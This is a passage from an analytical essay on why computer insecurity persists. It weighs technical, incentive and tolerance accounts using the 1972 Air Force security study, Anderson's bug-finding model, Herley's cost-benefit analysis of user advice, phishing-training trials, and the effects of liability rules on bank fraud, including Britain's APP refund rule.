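On the incentive account, a rich customer that bears its own losses from break-ins should be able to get a secure computer. In 1972 the US Air Force was such a customer, and nobody could sell it one. It wanted people with different security clearances to share machines, but no system on the market could reliably keep a hostile user away from other people's secrets. The Air Force therefore ran separate computers for separate work, left some secret jobs until night, when it could disconnect the other terminals, and cleared everyone who used a system for the most secret data on it. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's estimate that these workarounds cost about $100 million a year. (James Anderson was a consultant, and a different person from Ross Anderson, whose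 arguments fill much of the previous section.)

### Why patching did not work

The usual way to secure a system was to have a "tiger team" break into it and then fix the flaws the team had used. Every tiger team the panel knew of had succeeded. After one break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to it. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort. The panel called patching "futile" for systems that had to keep secrets from their own users, and estimated what the alternatives would cost.

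| Approach | Cost per system | Attacker's cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite parts of it | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign it from scratch | $10 million or more | Blocked |

Only the first two rows are based on experience with real break-ins. By these figures, $500,000 of repairs raised the cost of an attack by just $5,000, an extreme case of the ineffective security spending in the Gordon–Loeb examples.

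Testing can't prove that a system is secure, because a failed attack shows only that this team found no flaw. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) described finding and fixing flaws as in most cases "unending". Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, however, broke into a major shared operating system and, in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, regarded such tests as a cost-effective way to improve security until better designs arrived. Both views can be right, since testing may make break-ins rarer without making a system safe for military secrets.

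In the last row of the table, the panel calls the problem "neither hopeless nor solved". It proposed a security kernel, a small program that would check every attempt by another program to read or change data against a list of permissions. The kernel had to be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to test completely. Existing systems failed these conditions. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system therefore had to be trustworthy itself, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

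### The attacker needs only one bug

In 2001, Ross Anderson used an imaginary attacker and defender to explain why the size of software matters so much. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer running Windows 2000. The defender, Brian, has to find the bugs before Paddy does.

Suppose Windows has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Testers would then find some bug about every thousand hours. Paddy has a day job and tests for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one. Brian has 10 million hours a year, roughly the work of 5,000 full-time testers, and finds about 10,000. That is 1% of the bugs, so the chance that he has found Paddy's is about 1%.

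The paper gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but those figures would require 100 million hours of testing, and correcting the error makes the defender's position worse. After T hours of testing, the probability that Brian has found a particular bug is 1 − e^(−T/1,000,000,000), so at his current rate he would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding it. Meanwhile, Paddy would find another bug every year. Anderson compared this to defending the Wild West, where "the men in black hats can strike anywhere".

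He considered three ways out. The first is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need 100,000 hours to find a useful one, which about 100 volunteers could provide. This is still a hundredth of Brian's effort.

The second is that a single fix might remove many bugs at once. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, in which input too long for the space set aside for it spills into memory that controls what the program does next. If half of the critical bugs were of this kind, a better compiler, the tool that turns code into a runnable program, might remove them all. But this would only double Paddy's work, and it wouldn't improve Brian's chance of having found any particular bug that remained. To raise Paddy's work to Brian's 10 million hours, the fix would have to remove 99% of the critical bugs. Memory-safe languages, which a later section covers, aim to remove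 many bugs at once in this way.

The third is to make the security-critical part small, as the Air Force panel had proposed. Suppose that part has only 1,000 bugs, and each takes a million hours to find instead of a billion because testers concentrate on so little code. Brian would then probably find all of them in his 10 million hours, leaving 0.05 bugs on average. This is the only one of the three that puts the odds in Brian's favor, but Anderson expected software companies to avoid it for the commercial reasons explained in the previous section.

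The calculation assumes that people search for bugs at random, which they don't. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, examined Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited a finder for 182 vulnerabilities, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of them (7.7%), usually within months of each other. In Anderson's example, a year of Brian's testing has only a 1% chance of finding a given bug. The comparison is loose because Anderson invented his numbers, but searchers seem to converge on the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar tools. This overlap helps Brian against ordinary attackers, but less against one who looks in unusual places.

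### Combining parts, and checking them

A system might be insecure even if engineers could make every component secure. Imagine a file server that gives documents only to computers inside an office, and a preview tool, also inside the office, that fetches any address a visitor types and displays the result. Each works as its designers promised, but together they let any visitor read the documents. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. The Air Force panel had anticipated this problem in computer networks. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, warned that linked computers appeared to interact safely but accepted messages from one another on the assumption that the sender was secure, so a hostile user who took over one might compromise them all.

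No program can check every other program for security. If a checker could determine whether any given program would ever reveal a password file, it could also determine whether any given program finishes. For any program P that cannot read the file itself, one could write a new program that runs P and then prints the file. The new program reveals the file exactly when P finishes, so checking the new program would determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

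This result does not prevent programmers from proving that a particular program is safe. A checker can reject every program it fails to verify, though it will reject some safe ones. Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of possible states. But a program with one megabyte of memory can be in 2^8,000,000 states, far too many to check one by one. Machine-checked proofs, which later sections return to, avoid this problem by reasoning about many states at once.

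Any proof of security also needs a precise definition of "secure". The panel blamed much of the trouble on the lack of such a definition, because without one designers could not tell whether they had succeeded. Requirements also change. Manufacturers had designed their systems to contain accidents, not deliberate attacks, so the same code became insecure as soon as the Air Force gave accounts to people it did not fully trust. Attackers also invent new kinds of attack, or turn to software that nobody had thought of as a target. Ozment noted that between August and October 2004 researchers published 22 flaws in software for displaying images.

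### Do the bugs run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) doubted that finding bugs depletes the supply of them. If it did, a patient defender would eventually win. He even doubted that the search was worthwhile. Announcing a flaw also informs attackers, and many owners patch slowly, so finding and announcing flaws reduces attacks only if criminals would probably have found the same ones anyway. If an announced flaw leads to $1 million of damage, and one that criminals find first and use in secret leads to $1.2 million, then finding and announcing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if the chance that criminals would have found it exceeds 83%.

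Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities to track reports about one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. None showed a convincing decline in reports as it aged. When vulnerabilities were grouped by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The analysis most favourable to a decline pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, which biased it towards finding one. Even so, it implied that about half would still be undiscovered after 2.5 years. But the index often recorded the affected versions wrongly, and failing to detect a decline in noisy data is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

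Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, collected better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, back through the code's history to find when each one entered it. Of these, 87 were already there at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the old flaws, which would leave about 42. But half of the old flaws reported took more than 2.6 years to come to light.

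If the old flaws were all equally easy to find, the fall from 58 to 28 would mean that people found about 18% of the remaining ones each year. That is much better than Brian's 1%, but a flaw that an attacker discovered at random would still have about an 82% chance of going unreported for another year. The fall may also overstate the progress, since nobody measured how hard people were looking. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because, if bugs weren't running out in such a careful project, they presumably weren't running out anywhere. A decline there is weaker evidence about other projects than a lack of decline would have been.

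Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both, though part of the decline only reflects the shorter time people have had to find flaws in recent releases. New code was not reliably safer than old code had been when it was new, so developers kept adding flaws while others removed them. Overall, the evidence suggests that Rescorla was too pessimistic about old code, at least where people care about it, but that a program that keeps growing may never run out of bugs.

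### Who chose the complexity?

Supporters of the incentive account can accept nearly all of this and reply that programs are large and keep growing because that is what sells. They can find some support in the Air Force report, whose panel wrote that manufacturers had dismissed deliberate attacks as unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. The panel proposed a research programme costing about $30 million over six years, less than a third of what it thought the Air Force was losing every year, and warned that otherwise there was "little hope that spontaneous efforts will provide the technology needed". Ross Anderson wrote that companies often prefer an obscure design of their own to a standard, well-tested one, because customers are then less likely to leave and rivals find it harder to make compatible products.

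The difference between OpenBSD and Firefox also suggests that priorities matter. For most of their first nine years, Firefox had nearly ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenBSD's commitment to security, which included a large manual review of its code. But a browser, unlike an operating system, has to process whatever strangers send it as its main job, and attackers could exploit all but two of the Firefox flaws remotely without logging in. Mozilla also pays people to report flaws in Firefox, which probably increases the number found.

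Some complexity seems unavoidable even for developers who put security first. Version 2.4 of OpenBSD added software for encryption and for exchanging secret keys, and that software accounted for five of the 14 vulnerabilities that Ozment and Schechter traced to the release. The release's new code had about four times as many reported flaws per line as the original system, though security software also attracts more people looking for flaws. A small kernel doesn't solve this problem either, because an email program has to read its user's email, and a flaw in it can expose the messages even if the kernel is perfect.

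It is harder to say how much complexity customers would give up if they bore the full cost of insecurity. The Air Force had the choice of giving up complexity for security. The panel thought trusted developers could make existing machines adequately secure for a single purpose, such as answering database queries, if users couldn't write their own programs. But every system the panel examined had to let at least some people write programs.

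## The tolerance account: much security advice and spending is not worth its cost

The Air Force paid for workarounds rather than give up its users' programs. According to the tolerance account, much persistent insecurity comes from similar choices, many of them sensible. The argument is easiest to check for ordinary computer users, because the main thing security requires of them is time.

### Why users ignore security advice

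Experts tell people to choose strong passwords, check web addresses and heed their browser's warnings. Most people do little of this. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that they are behaving rationally, although experts often call them lazy. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If advice lowers a person's yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm would cost H, the advice is worth following only if the year's effort is worth less than Δp × H.

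Herley's main example is phishing, in which an email leads to a fake login page, such as a copy of PayPal's. The standard advice is to read the page's address. At first that meant watching for misspellings, such as a digit 1 in place of the letter l. Criminals then put the correct name in the wrong part of the address, so users had to learn which part counts. Some genuine addresses break the rules, since the address of a bank's site may not include the bank's name.

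Suppose following this advice takes a minute a day. Herley counted 180 million American adults online and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. He estimated direct phishing losses at $60 million a year, and assumed that 0.37% of users fell victim each year and spent ten hours recovering.

| | Per user per year | All 180 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Checking addresses for a minute a day | 365 minutes | $15.9 billion |
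| Victims' time spent sorting it out | 2.2 minutes | $97 million |
| Money lost to phishing | 33 cents | $60 million |

The advice therefore costs about 100 times as much as it would save by stopping all the phishing it targets. To be worth its cost, it would have to take less than 0.6 seconds a day.

Some of these inputs are uncertain. The $60 million came from earlier work by Herley and Florêncio, who thought that others had greatly exaggerated phishing losses. A few seconds between tasks may also cost people less than their hourly wage suggests. But even if all the losses were ten times higher, a minute a day would still cost ten times too much, though five seconds a day would be just about worthwhile.

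A more serious limitation is that the losses in the table are those that remain after people have taken their existing precautions. They are an upper limit on what extra effort could save, but existing effort may already save more than that. If everyone stopped being careful, phishing would be more profitable and more common. The calculation is therefore a good argument against new advice, but a weak argument for abandoning existing precautions.

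Part of Herley's explanation belongs to the incentive account. American banks refunded nearly all losses from online fraud, and federal rules limited customers' liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days, even if they had written their PIN on the card. Users therefore had little to gain from being careful. The comparison in the table supports the tolerance account because it counts everyone's phishing losses, including the banks'.

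Incentives also help explain why there is so much advice. An expert who writes a new rule doesn't bear the effort it demands of millions of people, so that effort is an externality. Herley compares the result to villagers overgrazing a shared pasture. Withdrawing an old rule brings its author some risk and no reward. The incentive account therefore predicts too much security where outsiders bear the effort, as well as too little where they bear the losses.

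### Warnings that were almost always false

A website's certificate is a digital document that lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of an address. If the certificate has expired or names a different site, the browser warns the user, because someone might be intercepting the connection. Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites rarely triggered one, because most had no certificate, which brought no warning in 2009, and the rest had valid ones. Almost all the warnings came from honest sites whose owners had made a mistake or issued their own certificates.

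When attacks are rare, it is hard to keep false alarms from outnumbering true ones. Suppose one visit in 1,000 reaches an honest site with a faulty certificate, and one in 10 million is intercepted by an attacker. Even if the browser never misses an attack, users will see 10,000 false alarms for every true one, so someone who always clicks through will almost always be right. Herley cites a survey of more than 400 people in which a majority ignored certificate warnings.

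But browsers' certificate checks may be the reason attackers rarely intercept connections. Herley accepted that the web could not do without certificates. His evidence shows that the warnings led users to ignore them, but it is little help in estimating how many attacks the certificate system deterred.

### Passwords and the compliance budget

Research on users' effort began before security economics was a named field. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse's *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999) grew out of a company's fast-rising bill for helping staff who had forgotten their passwords. According to net.wars' *Core values*, the accountants called Sasse in, not the IT department. Adams and Sasse found that people got round password rules because they had little motivation, understood the threats poorly and struggled to think of passwords that were both secure and memorable. They suggested teaching users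 more about the risks, but Herley replied that the security experts needed educating instead.

Herley cites an estimate that a typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so giving every account its own password would nearly quadruple the number to remember. Strong passwords don't help someone who types one into a fake page or whose computer has malware that records keystrokes. They also add little on a site that locks an account after a few wrong guesses, since even ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

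Herley's view of reused passwords is outdated. He thought reuse mattered mainly when a user fell for phishing or a dishonest employee stole a password, and he called the risk minor. Criminals now steal whole databases of passwords and try them automatically on other sites. Advice to avoid reuse, which was not worth the effort in 2009, may be worth following now, especially for people who use a password manager.

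Adam Beautement, Sasse and Mike Wonham introduced the idea of a *compliance budget* in 2008, meaning the limited effort employees will put into security before they start skipping rules. They found, for example, that staff routinely ignored orders to encrypt data on laptops and portable drives.

When employees have limited time for security, a rule with little benefit can do more harm than the time it wastes, by displacing a more useful one. Suppose an employee will spend five minutes a day on security. Encrypting files takes four minutes and prevents $300 of expected losses a year. A new password rule takes two minutes and prevents $10. If the employee follows the password rule first, they won't have time to encrypt files, and the company's expected losses will be $290 a year higher than without the rule.

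The clearest case of experts withdrawing security advice is the rule that users must change their passwords regularly. Changing a password helps only if a thief waits before using it, and people who must change theirs every few months tend to make small, guessable alterations, such as adding 1 to the number at the end. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes security standards for federal agencies, advised against scheduled changes in 2017. Its 2025 revision forbids them but still requires a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. This supports Herley's view of that rule, though it was an easy case, since a rule that makes passwords worse would not be worth having even if it took users no time to follow.

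### Testing phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial of this practice among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023.

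The hospital system randomly divided them into five groups of nearly 4,000. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training that was either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them. Across the trial's ten emails, the trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The table shows four of the emails.

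| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. Suppose 10% of untrained employees would click on an email, and training cuts this to 8.3%. If an attacker emails 20 people, the chance that nobody clicks rises from 12% to 18%. If the attacker emails 100, somebody will almost certainly click either way.

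The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. Users completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between clicking and how recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course. That finding is weaker because everybody had to take the course, so there was no untrained group.

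The trial covered a single organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. It also didn't measure whether trained staff reported attacks sooner, which could protect their colleagues. Still, other large studies point the same way. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees in which optional training after a click didn't help. In the trained group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group.

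*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), by contrast, reports that fake emails with immediate feedback cut employees' susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. Falls over time are hard to interpret, because the San Diego click rate ranged from 2% to 31% depending on the email. The same study found that, at times of heavy hiring, new employees were less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing, which suggests training aimed at them might be better value.

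Past clicking also helps identify people at risk. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 campaigns of fake emails that a university sent to 19,341 staff. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else, even though clicking had brought up a training page. They estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and attributed much of the remaining gap to lasting differences between people. The estimate depends on their statistical adjustments because the data came from ordinary records, not a trial.

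There is good evidence that the usual phishing training isn't worth much, but that doesn't mean employers should tolerate phishing. Ho and colleagues recommend spending the money instead on technical defences, such as physical security keys and password managers that refuse to fill in a password on the wrong site. Training's failure also fits the technical account, since nobody seems to know a practical way to teach thousands of busy people to spot a convincing fake.

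### Does society lose much from insecurity?

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, extended the argument from users to society in his essay *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019). Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) reprints much of it. Experts had warned for decades of a "digital Pearl Harbor" unless engineers rebuilt computer systems from the ground up. Engineers mostly added small patches, and the disaster never came. Odlyzko suggested that Hurricane Maria did far more damage to Puerto Rico than any cyberattack had done to a large population. Most of the big computer failures had come from ordinary bugs and operators' mistakes rather than attacks.

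In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, Odlyzko had earlier imagined a Martian who would conclude from the newspapers that computer security was in crisis. The 2019 essay described the world as "doing remarkably well overall". Reported losses fit that description. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, about 0.07% of US GDP.

Odlyzko accepts the main claim of the technical account, that nobody knows how to build a complex system that is truly secure. He concludes that people should manage the risk as they manage fires and burglary. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, he recommended familiar measures such as two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Above all, he wanted organisations to keep backups that attackers can't easily corrupt, since these help them recover from a solar storm as well as from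 a hacker. He thought defending against hostile states was mainly a job for governments, just as most citizens aren't expected to build their own fallout shelters.

In the same interview, Odlyzko said that organisations could have prevented most damaging attacks with methods that experts had taught for decades. He inferred from their failure to do so that security had not been very important. That inference works only if the people who made the choice would have borne the loss, and the incentive account explains the same neglect by saying that the loss would have fallen on others. Odlyzko's observation that society has prospered is better evidence for his conclusion, because it covers everybody's losses.

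Even so, a loss can be small compared with the economy and still be worth preventing. A $1 billion programme that would save $3 billion a year is worth funding whether or not a $3 billion loss is a crisis. Odlyzko makes a strong case against drastic rebuilding but a weaker one against cheap fixes that firms have neglected, several of which he recommends himself.

### Counting the cost of cybercrime

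Settling the argument would require knowing what insecurity costs. Ross Anderson and colleagues, including Moore, tried to measure the cost of cybercrime in 2012 and again in 2019. As Moore explains, they separated several figures that other estimates combine. *Direct losses* fall on victims and include intangible losses, such as damage to a hacked shop's reputation. *Indirect losses* fall on everyone else, for example when news of the hack makes people afraid to shop online. *Defence costs* are what people spend on prevention. Criminals' revenue is a separate figure, usually far smaller than the harm they cause.

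Spam can cost recipients far more than it earns the spammer. Herley describes a campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of them reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000. That is about ten times the spammer's sales, not counting the cost of filters and network capacity.

Anderson and colleagues found that indirect losses and defence costs were typically much larger than direct losses. Co-author Richard Clayton summed up the 2019 results in a talk, and Schneier (2019) repeated his points in *Entries Tagged "cybersecurity"*. Payment fraud had grown since 2012, but card sales had grown faster. Tax and welfare fraud still involved the largest sums, and people were spending more on defence than they were losing.

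That last finding seems to favour the tolerance account, but it doesn't prove that people overspend. A town may spend more on its fire service than it loses to fires, because without the service it would lose much more. Whether people overspend on security depends on how much losses would rise if they spent a little less, and the evidence on that is thin. Moore calls the effect of firms' security spending on their financial losses a largely open question. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues recommended spending less on products such as antivirus software, but more on catching criminals.

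They refused to add their figures into a single total because some of the ranges were too wide, and because there was too little data to give any figure for espionage, theft of trade secrets or attacks on infrastructure. Suppose one crime costs between $8 billion and $10 billion, and another between $5 billion and $500 billion. The total lies between $13 billion and $510 billion, a range too wide to be of much use because the cost of the second crime is so uncertain. Many companies publish totals in the trillions anyway, and Moore found that most of these rested on a questionable method or none.

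### Losses that the sums leave out

Some of the harm from ignored advice falls on strangers. Herley's phishing calculation includes the banks' losses, but not the spam that an infected computer sends or the harm to patients whose records leak when a nurse clicks on a bad link. For phishing alone, these uncounted harms would have to be about 100 times the counted losses to justify each user spending a minute a day on precautions. They could more easily justify a precaution that takes a few seconds, or one that a software company can build in so that users don't have to do anything.

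This objection applies more strongly to companies' choices, because one decision can affect millions of people. In 2017 criminals stole the credit records of 143 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau. Moore notes that the breach harmed those people, other financial institutions that faced more fraud, and the US government, because the records included those of employees with security clearances. Equifax did not bear the full cost, so its earlier spending on security does not show what the protection was worth. Lina Alkarmi, Armin Sarabi and Mingyan Liu address the size of such outside losses in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, a paper accepted for WEIS 2026. Their size matters because the right security budget can be several times larger once outsiders' losses count, as the Gordon–Loeb examples showed.

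Victims also hide losses. Some companies would rather pay for an attack themselves than make an insurance claim that might reveal it. Researchers have tried to get around this by studying how a company's share price changes when it announces a breach. Moore cites a review of 16 such studies, all but one of which found a modest fall. That suggests investors don't regard most breaches as disasters. But a share price reflects only the shareholders' losses, and the studies miss breaches that stayed secret.

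Reported losses have also grown greatly since Herley wrote. If 250 million American adults are now online, a minute a day from each of them costs about $22 billion a year at his hourly rate. Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 were almost as large. That total covers every kind of cybercrime, including investment scams and losses to businesses, so it isn't directly comparable to his $60 million, and no single habit would prevent all of it. But spending that minute on advice that worked against many kinds of fraud would no longer be obviously absurd, and if much of the loss goes unreported, it might save more than it costs.

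### Rare disasters

The most difficult objection for Odlyzko is that past losses may be a poor guide to the average loss. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 trillion. The average cost is $10 billion a year, yet there is a 74% chance that thirty years will pass without such an attack. Thirty years without one would be good evidence against a 10% yearly chance, since that would happen only about 4% of the time, but would do little to distinguish a 1% chance from no chance.

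Computer failures are also more likely than burglaries to happen all at once, because many organisations run the same software. Moore blames a huge spike in ransomware on a single flaw in the way Windows shares files. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, agreed that the feared catastrophes had not happened but worried that they would. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier (2019) expected security to become "a matter of life and death" once computers drive cars and run machinery.

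Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, devoted the main lecture at the field's annual workshop in June 2026 to systemic risk. According to the abstract in WEIS's *Program* (2026), Athey considers catastrophic failures likely as AI makes attackers more capable, and aims to explain why firms and governments do so little about a danger that almost everyone acknowledges. Odlyzko took such inaction as a sign that the danger was modest. Athey instead looks to incentives for the explanation, and proposes that governments change them through regulation, market incentives and free public tools.

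For very large losses, Athey's reading is more plausible, because a firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $200 million has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost other people $10 billion. Removing that risk is worth about $100 million a year to everyone else but at most $2 million to the owners, because the company would go bankrupt. If the owners don't act, we can infer almost nothing about whether the danger is real.

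Odlyzko told *Communications of the ACM* that a digital Pearl Harbor would surely happen. He advised preparing to recover from it, as people do for earthquakes, because nobody can prevent every attack. This makes sense if recovery is cheaper than prevention, which it may well be for a company with good backups. The advice is harder to apply to stolen medical records, because nobody can make them secret again.

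## What happened when banks were made to pay for fraud

Bank fraud is a good test of what the incentive account predicts when losses shift from one party to another, because fraud happens every day and some countries have changed who pays for it. Catastrophes are too rare to show how much incentives matter.

### Disputed cash withdrawals

Anderson opened his 2001 paper by comparing cash-machine fraud in four countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, so the European banks don't seem to have saved money by tolerating fraud.

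However, the four countries also differed in their criminals, police and banking systems, any of which might explain some of the gap. Differences in how banks counted fraud probably don't explain it. The European banks, whose customers usually lost disputes, would have recorded many real thefts as customers' mistakes, while American banks, which gave refunds easily, would have counted some false claims as fraud. Both errors would make the gap look smaller. But Anderson gave no fraud figures, so it is hard to say how large the effect was.

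### Chip cards in American shops

The United States later changed its own rules, which allows a comparison within one country. Criminals could easily copy the magnetic stripe on a payment card, but a chip is very hard to copy. European banks had used chips for years, but American shops had little reason to buy chip readers because the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss from counterfeits. In October 2015 the main card networks shifted that loss to the shop if the card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it.

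Shops then installed chip readers, and counterfeit fraud in shops fell sharply. The technology was not new, so the change in liability probably explains much of the timing. Meanwhile fraud grew on online purchases, where the chip gives no protection because a thief needs only the card's details. Some of this fraud had moved from shops, but online shopping was growing anyway, so it is hard to say how much.

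Britain adopted chips earlier and has a longer record. The table uses figures from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

| Losses on British cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Online, phone and mail-order purchases | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| All card fraud | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |
| Card fraud per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

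Criminals typically use counterfeit British cards in countries that have not yet adopted chips. Losses from these counterfeits fell most between 2016 and 2020, while American shops were installing chip readers, so British banks may have benefited from a rule made for American banks.

Remote purchases still account for about 70% of card fraud, but the fraud that chips prevented doesn't seem to have all moved there. Fraud fell by about a third relative to spending, though one-time passcodes and better detection probably caused much of the drop. Criminals adapted to the passcodes by tricking people into reading them out. The number of remote purchase frauds more than doubled, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132.

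### Britain's refund rule

The most thorough evidence comes from *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, a newer kind of fraud in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, for example by posing as the victim's bank or selling goods that don't exist. British banks already refunded most thefts that customers hadn't authorised, but they had more room to refuse APP victims, who had approved the payments.

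Many large banks signed a voluntary refund code in 2019. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of what their customers lost, while firms outside the code, excluding one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17%. The firm that received the stolen money usually paid nothing, even though the criminal needs an account to receive it and the receiving firm decides who can open one and monitors its activity.

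In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds to fraud victims compulsory for Faster Payments, the system that handles most British bank transfers. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100. It can also refuse customers who took too little care, unless they were vulnerable in a way that contributed to the loss. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a victim's own accounts.

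Splitting the cost equally gives both firms a reason to act, but a weaker one than either would have if it bore the full cost. Suppose a check costs £60 and would stop a £100 scam. The two firms together would gain £40 from it, but either would lose £10 by paying for it alone. Under the voluntary code, a bank that refunded its customers in full would have made that check, while the receiving firm wouldn't have made even a £5 one. The rule therefore helps most where the receiving firm hasn't taken cheap precautions.

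### The first year

The regulator commissioned *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The evaluation used monthly figures from firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments to compare April to December 2023 with the first twelve months of the rule. It treated the nine months in between separately, because firms were already preparing for the rule, and adjusted for a rise in scams every summer.

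Fraud fell by £6.1 million a month under the rule, or £73 million a year, a drop of 21%. With other reasonable choices about dates and seasons, the estimated fall is between £5.5 million and about £7.7 million a month. Fraud fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent through Faster Payments, as the total value of those payments grew. Refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%, but firms paid out about the same amount as before because there was less fraud to refund.

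The number of fraudulent payments fell less steadily. It averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after it, but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from low-value scams such as fake sales. Some firms also said that criminals were asking victims to split a large payment into several small ones to avoid detection.

The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the worst firms improved most. Before the rule, stolen money as a share of all money received was 25 to 40 times as high at the worst firms as at the best. The five worst then cut that share by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%. The pattern for money sent by victims was similar but weaker. One firm outside the old code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new fraud controls, which its chief executive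 had ordered after reviewing how much refunds might cost.

These gaps are hard to reconcile with the technical account, since some firms evidently kept most fraudsters out while others didn't. But the gaps may partly reflect different customers. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period also tend to improve in the next, even if they change nothing. This is unlikely to explain falls as large as 94%, but it would exaggerate the pattern.

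The larger problem is that the rule covered every firm at once, which left no control group, and other defences arrived at about the same time. Britain extended a service that checks whether the account name matches the person the customer means to pay, in October 2023 and again in October 2024. A law in force from 30 October 2024 gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments. The name check already covered about 90% of transactions, so its extension probably mattered less than the refund rule, but nobody can separate the effects precisely. Frontier Economics concluded that the rule was a key cause of the fall but declined to say exactly how much of it the rule caused. The Payment Systems Regulator was less careful and attributed the whole £73 million to its policy when it announced the results.

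### Did the prevention cost more than the fraud?

Frontier Economics estimated the extra costs at £44–56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud and the rest for handling claims and reporting. The estimate excludes refunds because they only move the loss from the victim to the banks.

The table shows how the balance changes when two less certain items are added.

| | Effect per year |
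|---|---|
| Fall in fraud so far observed | +£73 million |
| Extra costs to payment firms | −£44 to −£56 million |
| **Balance** | **+£17 to +£29 million** |
| Fall in scams that victims have yet to report, if they fell as much as the others | +£18 million |
| Rise in scams that send money abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
| **Balance with both** | **−£4 to +£8 million** |

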